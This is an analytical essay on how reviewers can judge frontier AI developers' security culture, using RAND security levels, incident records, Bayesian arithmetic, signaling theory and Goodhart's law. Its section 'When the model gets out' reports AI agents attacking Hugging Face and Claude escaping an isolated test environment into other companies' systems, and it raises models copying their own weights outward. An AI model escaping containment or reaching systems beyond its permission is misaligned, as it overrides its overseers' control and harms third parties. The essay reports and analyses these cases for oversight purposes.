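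It is also hard to tell which network to measure. When a victim's website ran on a hosting company's computers, the researchers had to score the host's whole network. If a developer rents its data centers, its score would partly reflect the owner's network, and Google DeepMind's score would be hard to separate from Google's. A bad score would be a mild warning about a developer's habits, but people could learn little from a good one about how the developer protects model weights.

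### Questionnaires and insurance claims

Insurers can go further because they ask customers about their internal controls and later see which customers make claims. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan reported such a comparison. The control most strongly associated with fewer incidents was hardening, which means changing settings and switching off features that an attacker could use. Requiring a second proof of identity at login helped mainly when companies applied it everywhere. That resembles Angst and colleagues' finding that hospitals benefited more from security technology when they built it into their routines.

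Marsh sells insurance and security advice, so it has a commercial interest in finding that security controls work. Liu and colleagues' work raises a similar concern because two of the researchers held positions at QuadMetrics, a security scoring company. These interests don't make the findings wrong, but independent researchers would need the underlying data to check them.

Customers have some reason to answer an insurer honestly, because a false answer could cost them a payout, but they also have a reason to overstate their security controls, because better answers can lower the premium. The bigger problem with using insurance claims to judge AI developers is that claims only cover losses somebody has noticed.

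### OpenAI and Anthropic on the RAND scale

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 on RAND's five-level scale. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. The rating implies that the companies can keep out most criminal groups but not skilled hackers working for a government. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

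Anthropic disputed this description of the assessments and said RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. RAND does not appear to have published them, so outsiders can't tell what evidence it used or what separates "at" SL3 from "just below" it.

The objection is serious because an assessor who can't look inside may underrate a secretive but well-protected developer. But missing information can also hide weaknesses. The second company in the earlier example, where two approvers signed without reading, would look better to an assessor who saw only its written policy. Lack of access makes the rating less certain, but it doesn't show that the true level is higher than the rating.

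Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that neither was fully at SL3. She may have relied on some of the same evidence as the reviews, so her view may not be independent confirmation. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that she said better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting employees' access. These measures could slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do much more and should be required to.

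*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from earlier in 2026, also placed frontier developers at roughly SL3 but did not explain how it reached this rating. It mentioned that Anthropic already allowed only approved programs to run, which is one of the controls on RAND's SL4 list. Anthropic also limited how much data could leave its network, but did not enforce the limit in hardware, which SL4 requires. Because the levels are cumulative, a developer could have several such advanced controls and still fail SL3 over one neglected weakness.

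One rating for a whole company can also hide differences between its models. The essay lists several kinds of models that developers use internally, including versions without safeguards and models deliberately trained to misbehave. Some may never go through the tests that would trigger stronger protection. A criminal would probably prefer a version without safeguards to the public version, so a reviewer needs to know which models a rating covers.

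Ratings can also go out of date even if the developer changes nothing, because RAND defines its levels by the attackers a system can stop. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. If criminals can now do what only governments could do before, controls that once met SL3 may no longer do so.

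### What Anthropic says its safeguards leave out

Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 supports much of the outside assessment. As Faisal describes it, the company said that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It put sophisticated insiders "out of scope" for its current safeguards, along with nation-states using novel chains of zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about.

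This is stronger evidence than the anonymous accounts, because a company preparing to sell shares to the public has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. It is also relevant to the dispute about SL3, which is supposed to cover insiders as well as criminal groups. If Anthropic's safeguards don't cover sophisticated insiders, they may not fully meet that level, depending on how capable an insider RAND means.

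Anthropic added that no frontier developer met the necessary standard, and that it was investing heavily to do so. Its statement about competitors deserves less weight than its statement about itself, because Anthropic presumably has no more access to their internal systems than RAND had to Anthropic's.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI seem to have no comparable public assessment on the RAND scale. The two developers with reported ratings also received roughly the same one, so a reviewer can't use these ratings to test whether developers with higher ratings have fewer incidents.

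### Grades for what companies publish

The Future of Life Institute's index covers all five developers, but it barely measures security. Its July 2026 edition uses 37 indicators in six areas, and seven experts graded the companies. The institute says it cannot assess what companies invest in protecting their model weights because they rarely disclose it. Instead, the index covers how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. A developer could test thoroughly whether its model helps hackers and still protect its weights poorly.

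Other indicators have similar limits. The one for bug bounties covers problems in how models behave, not break-ins. The institute also admits that its focus on observable practices may undervalue safety culture, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

Security counts more directly in the index's grades for safety frameworks, the documents in which developers describe how they will handle severe risks. The institute takes its indicators for these grades from SaferAI, a nonprofit that also ranks such documents. One indicator, risk treatment, includes how a company controls access to its models. Anthropic received a B− for its frameworks, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D.

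Google DeepMind's framework shows how far such a grade can be from practice. It recommends protection of at least SL2 for models that could give significant help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. The index credits the company for this mapping, but the company refers to RAND's goals and principles rather than the concrete measures RAND set out for each level. The framework is useful for learning what the company thinks it should do, but it doesn't show whether the company has done it.

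For xAI, the index lists safety training, instructions to the model, and filters on inputs and outputs. These measures are meant to stop customers from misusing the model, not to prevent theft of its weights.

The experts could also weigh the indicators within each area as they liked, so nobody can extract a separate security score from the final grade. Brundage and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that outsiders lack reliable ways to check whether developers' safety and security claims are accurate. Careful grading of public documents doesn't solve this problem, because the graders rely on those same claims as evidence.

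### Thefts, leaks and break-ins

The known incidents at the five developers differ widely in seriousness. At OpenAI, the main ones are the copying of research discussions from a staff forum in 2023 and the recording device found in 2026. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026).

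*AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reports that the Hacktron break-in was part of a bug-hunting program, so it is odd to count it alongside thefts. A few people with a commercially available model were able to find a way in, which reflects poorly on OpenAI's defenses. But outsiders were also willing to look for weaknesses through such a program, as the company wanted.

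Anthropic had three security incidents in March and April 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. A misconfigured content management system revealed information about its Mythos Preview model before the company was ready to announce it. Later in March, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. In April, a group of unauthorized users reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day the company began the model's limited release.

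The April incident was the most serious of the three because the users reached a model that Anthropic had decided not to release widely. Reaching a model is still less harmful than copying its weights, since the developer can cut off access when it finds out. The essay treats the three incidents as signs of a low standard of security. That is a fair judgment of Anthropic's general habits, but a company that manages its website carelessly can still guard its weights well.

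In Google's best-known case, an engineer at the company stole confidential files about the chips and software in its AI data centers. US prosecutors charged him in 2024, after he had left, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. He worked for Google, not Google DeepMind specifically, but the files described technology used to train advanced models.

Meta is the only one of the five known to have lost control of a leading model's weights. In early 2023 it gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Nobody needed to break into Meta, because it had already sent copies to many outsiders. The leak is better evidence of Meta's willingness to share that model than of how it protects weights it wants to keep secret.

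An xAI employee left an access key on GitHub. The security journalist Brian Krebs reported in May 2025 that the key could have let anyone use private xAI models for about two months. In August 2025, xAI also sued a former engineer, accusing them of taking trade secrets about its Grok models, though the lawsuit is only xAI's account.

### When the model gets out

Some of the most alarming events of 2026 were intrusions by AI models rather than thefts or leaks. In July, two OpenAI agents (AI models that act on their own) attacked Hugging Face. According to Zimmermann (2026), Anthropic then reviewed its own models and found that Claude had also left a supposedly isolated test environment and reached the systems of three companies.

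In these cases the developers lost control of what a model was doing, but no outsider took anything from them. Counting them as thefts would make OpenAI and Anthropic look worse at guarding secrets than the evidence supports. The cases still matter for security because isolating a network helps contain models and keep attackers out. A developer that wrongly believes a test environment is isolated may also be wrong about other parts of its network.

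The distinction would disappear if a model copied its own weights to an outside computer. *Closing the AI Security Gap* treats this as one way an internal model could become an insider threat. None of the five developers is publicly known to have lost a model's weights this way.

Timing also matters for any comparison, because Anthropic reviewed its models only after OpenAI's agents had reached Hugging Face. There seem to be no similar public cases at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, but that could mean their models stayed contained, nobody checked, or the companies kept the results private.

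### Did better-rated developers have fewer incidents?

The table lists the index's overall scores, out of 4.3, alongside the known thefts, leaks and break-ins. It leaves out the Hacktron break-in and the cases where models escaped during tests.

| Developer | Index score, July 2026 | Known incidents | How outsiders learned of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Two accidental leaks and unauthorized use of a model, 2026 | The leaked material was publicly visible; reports of the unauthorized use |
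| OpenAI | 2.28 | Forum intrusion, 2023; recording device, 2026 | Press report a year later; criminal charge |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Theft of files by an engineer at Google, charged in 2024 | Criminal charge |
| Meta | 1.32 | Leak of Llama's weights, 2023 | Copies circulated online |
| xAI | 0.65 | Exposed access key and alleged theft of trade secrets, 2025 | A journalist; the company's lawsuit |

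Better-rated developers did not have fewer known incidents. Anthropic has the highest score and the most known incidents, while Meta has a much lower score and only one. However, this count treats an embarrassing website error as equal to the loss of a model's weights, and weighting incidents by harm might make Meta's record the worst.

A slightly better test is whether ratings predict later incidents. Anthropic also had the highest grade in the index's winter 2025 edition, and its three incidents followed within months. That grade would have been a poor forecast of Anthropic's security, but the index was not designed to forecast security, and one company's incidents in one spring are very little evidence about ratings in general.

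Better-rated companies could have longer lists of known incidents because they disclose more, even if they were more secure. Ten of the index's 37 indicators are about sharing information, and one of those covers reporting serious incidents, so a developer that tells the public about its failures can earn a better grade while adding to its list of incidents.

Developers voluntarily announced few of the incidents in the table. The rest came out through prosecutors, journalists or publicly accessible material. Journalists pay more attention to OpenAI and Anthropic than to most of their competitors. Google and Meta have many more employees in other businesses, which makes it harder to decide which of their incidents belong in the comparison. Because the comparison covers only five developers, one undisclosed theft could reverse the ranking.

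## How far should these signs move a reviewer's estimate?

The records of five developers are too little data to show how much a sign should change a reviewer's estimate. A reviewer can still calculate the change under stated assumptions using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The percentages in the worked example below are invented, because nobody seems to have measured how common these signs are among secure and insecure AI developers.

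### One good sign

Suppose a reviewer starts with a 30 percent chance that a developer is secure, meaning that it meets the security level its models require. The reviewer then learns that the developer has a good sign, such as a security chief who reports to the chief executive. Suppose 90 percent of secure developers and 60 percent of insecure ones have this sign.

Among 100 such developers, 30 are secure, and 27 of those have the sign. Of the 70 insecure developers, 42 have it. So 27 of the 69 developers with the sign are secure, or about 39 percent.

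The same calculation is quicker with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 30 percent is odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The likelihood ratio is how much more often the sign appears in secure developers than in insecure ones, here 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. Bayes' rule is then a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

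Multiplying 0.43 by 1.5 gives odds of 0.64, which is again about 39 percent.

How far a sign should move the estimate depends heavily on what share of insecure developers also have it, which is probably what a reviewer knows least about. The estimate rises to only about 33 percent if 80 percent of them have the sign, but to 56 percent if 30 percent do.

### Three signs with one cause

Three good signs of this strength multiply the odds by about 3.4 (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5), which raises an estimate of 30 percent to about 59 percent. This is right only if the signs are independent within each group, meaning that having one sign does not make the others more likely among secure developers or among insecure ones.

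In practice, signs often share a cause. Suppose a company preparing to sell shares hires a consultant, who recommends a bug bounty, a grander title for the security chief and a published policy on raising concerns. If companies that hire such consultants adopt all three and other companies adopt none, a reviewer who has seen the bounty learns nothing more from the title or the policy, and the estimate stays at 39 percent.

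Most cases lie in between. Suppose that, among developers with a bounty, 95 percent of the secure ones and 80 percent of the insecure ones also have a published policy. The policy then multiplies the odds that a developer is secure by only about 1.19. Together, the bounty and the policy raise the estimate to 43 percent, compared with 49 percent if the two signs were independent.

Money is another shared cause, since a developer with billions of dollars can afford a large security team, generous bounties and famous advisers whether or not its engineers follow the rules. Signs can also share a source. If the reviewer learned of all three from the developer's own report, one author's exaggeration could account for all of them. A payroll record and a former employee's account are more likely to be independent.

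### Why bad signs can be more informative

Now suppose the reviewer finds documented retaliation against someone who raised a security concern, and that such retaliation occurs at 5 percent of secure developers and 25 percent of insecure ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.2, which lowers the estimated probability that the developer is secure from 30 percent to about 8 percent. If the reviewer looks for retaliation and finds none, the ratio is 0.95/0.75, or about 1.27, which raises the estimate from 30 percent to only about 35 percent.

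Retaliation is more informative than the good sign because it is rare among secure developers, while the good sign is common among insecure ones. If 60 percent of insecure developers have a sign, finding it can multiply the odds that a developer is secure by at most 1/0.6, or about 1.67, even if every secure developer has it.

By the same logic, the absence of a common good sign should lower a reviewer's estimate. In the example, 10 percent of secure developers and 40 percent of insecure ones lack the sign, so its absence cuts the estimate from 30 percent to about 10 percent, nearly as much as retaliation does. A reviewer may therefore learn more from one missing ordinary precaution than from several in place.

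*Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2019) models an exception, a job market in which some employers can partly judge workers' ability for themselves. Some able workers skip the education that would have proved their ability, and the better-informed employers hire them anyway. A developer that lets expert assessors into its systems might likewise see no need for a certificate.

Herley (2016) describes a related asymmetry in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. A successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because an attack may not have happened yet. Herley had used a six-character password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that does not refute the claim that such passwords are unsafe.

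Nobody can observe that a system is secure, so nobody can prove a recommended measure unnecessary by pointing to a secure system that lacks it. The list of required measures therefore grows as new attacks appear, but no observation can shorten it. A reviewer who marks a developer down for a missing measure should have some reason, beyond its being on the list, to think that secure developers usually have it.

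Bad signs can also mislead. Famous companies will have more documented retaliation because journalists watch them more closely. If fame raises the rate of documented retaliation among secure developers from 5 to 15 percent, finding it lowers the estimate from 35 percent to only about 20 percent, instead of 8 percent. Many allegations are also disputed. A reviewer who thinks an allegation has an even chance of being true should end up at roughly 22 percent, about halfway between 8 and 35 percent.

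### Which attackers the developer has to stop

A reviewer's starting estimate depends on the level of security required. Perhaps 30 percent of developers could hold off a criminal group, but only 2 percent a capable state. Faisal describes security reviews that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, which makes a low figure reasonable for states.

| What the reviewer learns | Likelihood ratio | Estimate starting from 30% | Estimate starting from 2% |
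|---|---|---|---|
| One good sign | 1.5 | 39% | 3% |
| Three independent good signs | 3.4 | 59% | 6% |
| Three good signs with one cause | 1.5 | 39% | 3% |
| The good sign is missing | 0.25 | 10% | 0.5% |
| Documented retaliation | 0.2 | 8% | 0.4% |
| No documented retaliation | 1.27 | 35% | 2.5% |

Three independent good signs make it more likely than not that the developer can stop criminals, but leave only about a 6 percent chance that it can stop a capable state. Raising the second estimate from its starting point of 2 percent to above 50 percent would take ten independent signs of the same strength, and a reviewer is unlikely to find that many. Forecasts of breaches have a similar problem, because when breaches are rare, most of the companies flagged have no breach.

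Even 6 percent may be too high, because the likelihood ratio probably changes with the level too. Many developers that can't stop a state are good at stopping criminals, and these will often have the good signs. If this raises the share of insecure developers with each sign from 60 to 70 percent, three independent signs raise an estimate of 2 percent only to about 4 percent.

### Signs that insecure developers cannot afford

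When reviewers approve a training run or lower an insurance premium because of good signs, insecure developers have a reason to acquire those signs too. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when a sign remains informative under this pressure.

Spence's main example was education. Employers can't observe how productive applicants will be, so they offer higher pay to those with more schooling. If a given level of schooling took the same money, time and effort for everyone, everyone would choose the same level, and employers would learn nothing from it. Schooling separates applicants only if the more productive ones need less money, time and effort overall to get it.

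In Spence's numerical example, schooling costs the less productive workers twice as much. The same arithmetic applies to AI developers. Suppose a reviewer approves any developer that repairs every urgent flaw within a week for a year, and approval is worth $100 million to a developer. Suppose also that meeting this standard costs an insecure developer, whose systems are disorganized, twice as much as it costs a secure one.

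| Cost to an insecure developer | Cost to a secure developer | Who meets the demand |
|---|---|---|
| $80 million | $40 million | Both |
| $150 million | $75 million | Only the secure developer |
| $240 million | $120 million | Neither |

The reviewer learns something only in the middle case. A high cost alone is not enough. A bug bounty costs a careless company about as much as a careful one, so it would fail Spence's condition even if developers made it ten times as generous.

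How reliable a sign is also depends on the stakes. If approval becomes worth $1 billion, the insecure developer will spend $150 million to get it, and the demand no longer separates that developer from the secure one. A sign that worked well when little depended on it may therefore fail just when a reviewer has to decide about a very large training run.

Security signs differ from education in two reassuring ways. Schooling in Spence's example does not change how productive a worker is, but an insecure developer that spends $150 million on repairs becomes safer. Spence's job seekers also look for work too rarely to build a reputation for honest signals. Frontier developers are few and will meet the same reviewers again, so a developer caught faking one sign could lose the benefit of the others.

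CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, distinguishes four kinds of costly signal about AI. A company can tie its hands with a public commitment, so that it loses something if it backs down. It can sink costs at the start, for instance by building test facilities. It can take on installment costs, such as continuing verification, which it bears over time. Or it can take on reducible costs, which it bears up front but may recover later.

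Installments, meaning signals that require continued spending, look the most useful for judging culture, because an insecure developer has to keep spending for as long as it wants to look secure. Public commitments are weaker evidence when the company can rewrite them, as Anthropic did with its ASL-3 standard shortly before putting it into force. CSET warns that transparency meant as a signal can conflict with security, as it would if a developer published how it protects its model weights.

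### Safety departments and No Smoking signs

Companies also acquire these signs without any particular reviewer in mind. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organizations adopt many formal structures because courts, customers and the public expect them, whether or not they help with the work. Their examples include safety departments and programs, as well as No Smoking signs, which protect a company from charges of negligence even if nobody enforces the ban.

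Such structures can get in the way of daily work, so organizations separate the two, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. The organization chart satisfies outsiders while staff settle practical matters among themselves. This need not involve dishonesty. People assume their colleagues are doing their jobs properly and avoid checks that would embarrass anyone. The two approvers who sign without reading fit this description, and both could sincerely tell a reviewer that the company requires two approvals.

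The theory predicts that organizations in the same industry will look alike on paper and differ in practice. If that is true of AI developers, written policies and reporting lines have likelihood ratios close to 1 and should barely move a reviewer's estimate. Meyer and Rowan expected this decoupling of paper from practice mostly where outsiders find it hard to evaluate results. Protection against theft is very hard to evaluate because nobody may ever notice a theft. They also expected inspection to become ceremonial, with outside bodies accepting credentials at face value.

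Meyer and Rowan's argument was theoretical, and they proposed studies to test it but reported none. The hospital research on symbolic adoption offers it some indirect support. AI developers also differ from schools, one of Meyer and Rowan's main examples, because a developer could lose a great deal of money if a competitor obtained its model weights.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In the worked example, suppose reviewers begin to reward the good sign and insecure developers hurry to acquire it. The share of insecure developers with the sign rises from 60 to 95 percent, while the share of secure developers with it rises from 90 to 98 percent. The likelihood ratio falls from 1.5 to about 1.03, so seeing the sign now raises a reviewer's estimate that a developer is secure from 30 percent to only 31 percent.

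*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of intelligent agents, follows earlier work by Manheim and Garrabrant in listing four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. One of them, regressional Goodhart, happens because a measure and a goal are imperfectly correlated. The developer with the largest security team is probably not the most secure, just as the tallest basketball player is probably not the best. The paper calls this the easiest form to overcome, since Bayes' rule already accounts for it.

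Extremal Goodhart happens when a measure reaches values at which it no longer has its usual relationship to what it is meant to indicate. A security chief who refuses 6 percent of access requests may be more careful than one who refuses none, but if she refuses 60 percent, researchers may start keeping unofficial copies of the weights. In causal Goodhart, people change the measure without changing whatever made it informative. Suppose security chiefs who report to the chief executive tend to work at companies that respect them. A regulator could order every developer to adopt that reporting line, but the order wouldn't make companies respect their security chiefs. In adversarial Goodhart, the company deliberately exploits the measure, for instance by giving compliance staff security titles.

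Optimizing for a measure can be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law. They prove that which one occurs depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, with harm more likely when very large gaps are not too rare. For example, giving compliance staff new job titles is probably just useless, while discouraging internal security complaints to keep the count low is harmful.

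Website privacy seals are a rare case where researchers could measure how informative a rewarded sign was. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared seals on about half a million popular websites with the results of automated tests for spam, spyware and similar problems. Among sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, 5.4 percent were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of sites without one. These rates imply a likelihood ratio of about 0.45, so a TRUSTe seal was evidence against a site's trustworthiness.

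TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments, and it earned fees from the sites it certified. A competitor, BBBOnLine, checked applicants in more detail, and only 3 of the 287 sites with its privacy seal were untrustworthy. That implies a ratio of about 2.4, although three sites are too few for a firm conclusion. BBBOnLine was also slow to issue its seal, and it eventually closed the program to new applicants.

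TRUSTe's seal became less reliable over time. None of the 28 sites it had certified by January 1998 were untrustworthy, but 3.4 percent of the 1,554 it certified in January 2006 were. Edelman suggests that respectable early members gave the seal a good reputation, which worse sites could exploit until users noticed. However, he had no tests from the early years and judged past members by their later behavior.

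TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion when he circulated an early version. It said that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every certified site had to change something first. Both statements are compatible with his figures if the sites that applied were already worse than average. Edelman was on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, the company that ran the tests.

Security certificates may have a similar problem. Many customers ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor examines the supplier's controls, or for ISO 27001 certification. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports an anonymous whistleblower's claim that Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, fabricated evidence for both and sent customers to auditors who approved reports without proper checks. Delve disputes this and attributes the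 similarity of its reports to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. If the claim is true, some of Delve's customers may have unknowingly displayed a false sign.

### Which signs are hardest to fake

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the word "fakeability" for how easily a company can send a signal without doing what the signal is supposed to show. The table ranks the four groups of indicators from hardest to easiest to fake, based on the best evidence each can ordinarily provide. The ranking is a judgment, since nobody has measured how hard the indicators are to fake.

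| Rank | Group | Easy to produce | Hard to fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Treatment of staff | A written promise not to retaliate | Years in which people who raised concerns kept their jobs and won promotion |
| 2 | Authority | A title, a reporting line, a veto policy | A refusal that delayed a launch |
| 3 | Resources | A headcount that includes relabeled staff | Experienced people who spend their days protecting weights |
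| 4 | Openness to outsiders | A bug bounty, a summary of a favorable audit | Quick repairs of flaws that outsiders reported |

Treatment of staff ranks first because the evidence is spread among many people the company doesn't control, including some who have left. A company can still buy silence, as OpenAI's old exit agreements showed, so a lack of complaints is much easier to fake than a record of people who complained and went on to do well. Authority ranks above resources because a delayed launch hurts any developer, while a rich one can easily afford more staff. Openness ranks last because the developer usually decides what outsiders see.

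Treatment of staff ranks first among the groups of signs and openness ranks last, but the strength of the signs varies more within each group than between groups. For example, a dated record of quick repairs, which falls under openness, is better evidence than a new policy against retaliation, which falls under treatment of staff.

The age of the evidence also matters. Spence distinguishes signals, which people can alter, from indices, which they can't. A developer can change its reporting line next week, but it can't retroactively delay a 2024 launch. Behavior that predates any reward for it is close to an index, so Goodhart's law affects it much less. A developer could still forge old records, but it would have to persuade several people to lie, many of whom will later work for competitors.

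### Is a direct test enough?

Some people would ignore all these signs and rely on tests of the system itself. An organization chart is only indirect evidence of whether someone can copy a file, and an expert team could test that directly by trying to copy it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly says that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

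The arithmetic partly supports the testers. Suppose a strong outside team with an employee's credentials fails to reach the weights at 80 percent of secure developers and 20 percent of insecure ones. The likelihood ratio is then 4, so one passed test raises the probability that a developer is secure from 30 percent to about 63 percent, slightly more than three independent good signs do. A passed test is also harder to fake than those signs, provided the developer doesn't choose the team or restrict what it may try.

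A passed test shows only that the testing team failed with the methods it used in the weeks it had. Herley's asymmetry applies here as well, because a test can reveal a weakness but can't rule out others. A test at SL3 also gives the reviewer little evidence about attackers at SL4, who have more time and money and can recruit real employees.

Signs of security culture are useful mostly for estimating whether controls will keep working after a test. Suppose two developers pass the same test in March, and exceptions made by staff then disable 1 percent of the working controls each month at the first developer and 10 percent at the second. By September, 94 percent of the tested controls still work at the first and only 53 percent at the second. The March results were identical, but a reviewer who knew how each company treats engineers who refuse to grant exceptions might have guessed the difference.

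Evidence that culture predicts such decay is suggestive at best. At American nuclear plants, survey scores explained only a small part of later performance. The study that forecast incidents from network data is consistent with habits mattering, but it did not examine those habits. A reviewer who has a recent, demanding test should give it more weight than any organizational sign. The signs are most useful for deciding how long to trust the test result.

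### When a developer grows quickly

There seems to be no good study of how fast such signs become outdated as a company grows, but it can probably happen quickly. Suppose a developer has 1,000 employees when a reviewer surveys them and 3,000 two years later. If a tenth of the original staff leave each year, 810 remain, and the other 73 percent of the workforce joined after the survey.

Newcomers could still learn the old habits, since in Schein's account a group teaches its assumptions to new members. This works well when a recruit joins nine experienced colleagues, but this developer has almost three newcomers for every veteran. Many newcomers will therefore learn from people who arrived a few months before them, or bring habits from their previous employers.

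Growth can also weaken a control that nobody has changed. When 50 people work with the weights, an approver knows most of them and will notice an odd request. With 500, she doesn't recognize most of the names and has ten times as many requests to read.

If a developer has grown enough that there is an even chance the old signs no longer reflect how it works, the estimate should move halfway back to the starting figure of 30 percent. A developer at 59 percent after three good signs would fall to about 45 percent. One at 8 percent after documented retaliation would rise to about 19 percent, because bad signs also become outdated, especially if the managers responsible have left.

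A reviewer may need to lower the starting estimate itself, because a developer that triples in size has probably also trained better models that attract more capable thieves.

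## What should a reviewer ask a developer for?

Most public signs of security culture have records behind them that are harder to fake. For example, a published headcount comes from payroll data, and a working veto leaves records of disputes and their outcomes.

### Five requests

| Weak public sign | What to ask for | A good answer | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large security team | Security staff by function over two years, with vacancies and departures | The group that protects weights grew with its workload, and the developer filled vacancies within a few months | Most of the growth is in compliance, while the weights group has lost people and has old vacancies |
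| A veto policy or a senior title | Every case in which security objected to a launch or a grant of access, and who prevailed | Security won some expensive arguments, and a named executive signed each override | No record, or security lost whenever a launch date was at stake |
| A written security policy | The register of exceptions to it | Each exception has an owner, a reason and an expiry date, and most have ended | An empty register, or exceptions that managers keep renewing |
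| A bug bounty or a passed test | The dates on which each finding arrived and someone confirmed the repair | Serious findings took days or weeks, and the developer can explain the late ones | Only an average, or many findings that managers closed by "accepting the risk" |
| A promise not to retaliate | Confidential interviews with staff the reviewer picks, and with former staff released from secrecy terms | A full staff list, and signed releases within days | The developer picks the people, or its lawyer sits in |

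A breakdown of security staff by function can reverse the impression that the total gives. Suppose a security team grew from 40 people to 60 in two years. The developer could truthfully announce that the team had grown by half, even if compliance staff went from 8 to 31, the group protecting model weights shrank from 12 to 9, and everyone else stayed at 20.

A log of objections may leave out the embarrassing ones, so the reviewer should also choose ten launches and read the messages staff exchanged before each. If the log includes only two of eight objections in those messages, it probably misses most objections. Staff who know that outsiders will read the log may also start objecting by phone, and interviews are the best way to check for this.

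An exception is temporary permission to break a rule, as when an engineer gets broad access to weights to fix a fault. The reviewer should compare the register of exceptions with a list of the accounts that can actually read the weights. If there are 140 such accounts, the ordinary rules allow 80, and the register covers another 15, then 45 are unexplained. This is probably the most useful comparison a reviewer can make, because the list comes straight from the access system and the reviewer can watch an engineer produce it.

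The reviewer should ask for the dates when each security flaw was reported and repaired, because an average repair time can leave out flaws that are still open. Suppose penetration testers, who attack a company's systems with its permission, report ten flaws. The company repairs eight in an average of 10 days, and the other two are still open after 300 days. If it averages only the repaired flaws, it can report 10 days. The reviewer should also have the testers recheck a few of the repairs.

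A reviewer can find a common problem with twelve interviews. Suppose a fifth of a large staff have felt pressed to approve requests without reading them, and would say so. If the reviewer picks twelve people at random, the chance that none of them is in that group is about 7 percent. If only 15 people run the systems that hold the model weights, the reviewer should interview all of them, which also makes it harder for their manager to work out who complained.

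Former staff can speak more freely than current staff, but they need a written release from confidentiality because the law protects only some security complaints. The developer can limit the release to conversations with the reviewer, so it needn't make any secrets public. Some former staff will have grievances, so the reviewer should ask them for events and dates that the records can confirm.

A reviewer can also learn from a refusal. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. Declining to email a register of exceptions is a sensible precaution if the developer lets the reviewer read it on site. A developer that offers no alternative deserves more suspicion.

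### Three weeks before a training run

Suppose a reviewer has 15 working days to decide whether a developer may start a large training run. On the first day she asks for the list of accounts and the register of exceptions, which engineers can export in a few hours. She also asks for the log of objections, the names of security staff who left in the past two years, and signed releases for them. She asks for the releases this early because the company's lawyers may take a week over them.

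The reviewer postpones asking for the staffing breakdown because someone would have to sort employees by function, and she would learn little about this run from it. Three weeks is also too short to commission a demanding penetration test, so she asks for the open findings from the last one.

By the end of the first week the reviewer has found 45 unexplained accounts. The log contains one objection, from an engineer who wanted to remove contractors' access. The head of research overruled it. In the second week she interviews twelve current employees and four former ones. Several describe the same spring deadline as the point when approvals became automatic, and one former employee remembers making two objections that aren't in the log. In the third week the developer finds one of the two in an old support ticket.

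The reviewer still can't say whether the developer's security culture is good, but she knows enough to set conditions. The developer must remove the 45 accounts before the run starts, and she can check this with a new export. It must also supply the staffing breakdown and all the repair dates within six weeks, and she will decide again before the run is a third complete.

Approving the run in stages makes sense because a thief gains less from a partly trained model than from a finished one. But the second decision is useful only if the reviewer can stop the run, and by then the developer will have spent a great deal of money on it. She should therefore insist on anything essential before the run starts. If she has three days instead of three weeks, she should ask only for the accounts and the exceptions.

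### What the EU can already demand

The EU's AI Office has formal powers to ask such questions. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for companies whose models fall in the AI Act's "systemic risk" category, which covers the most advanced models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its capacity is modest, with 36 staff in its evaluation unit in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

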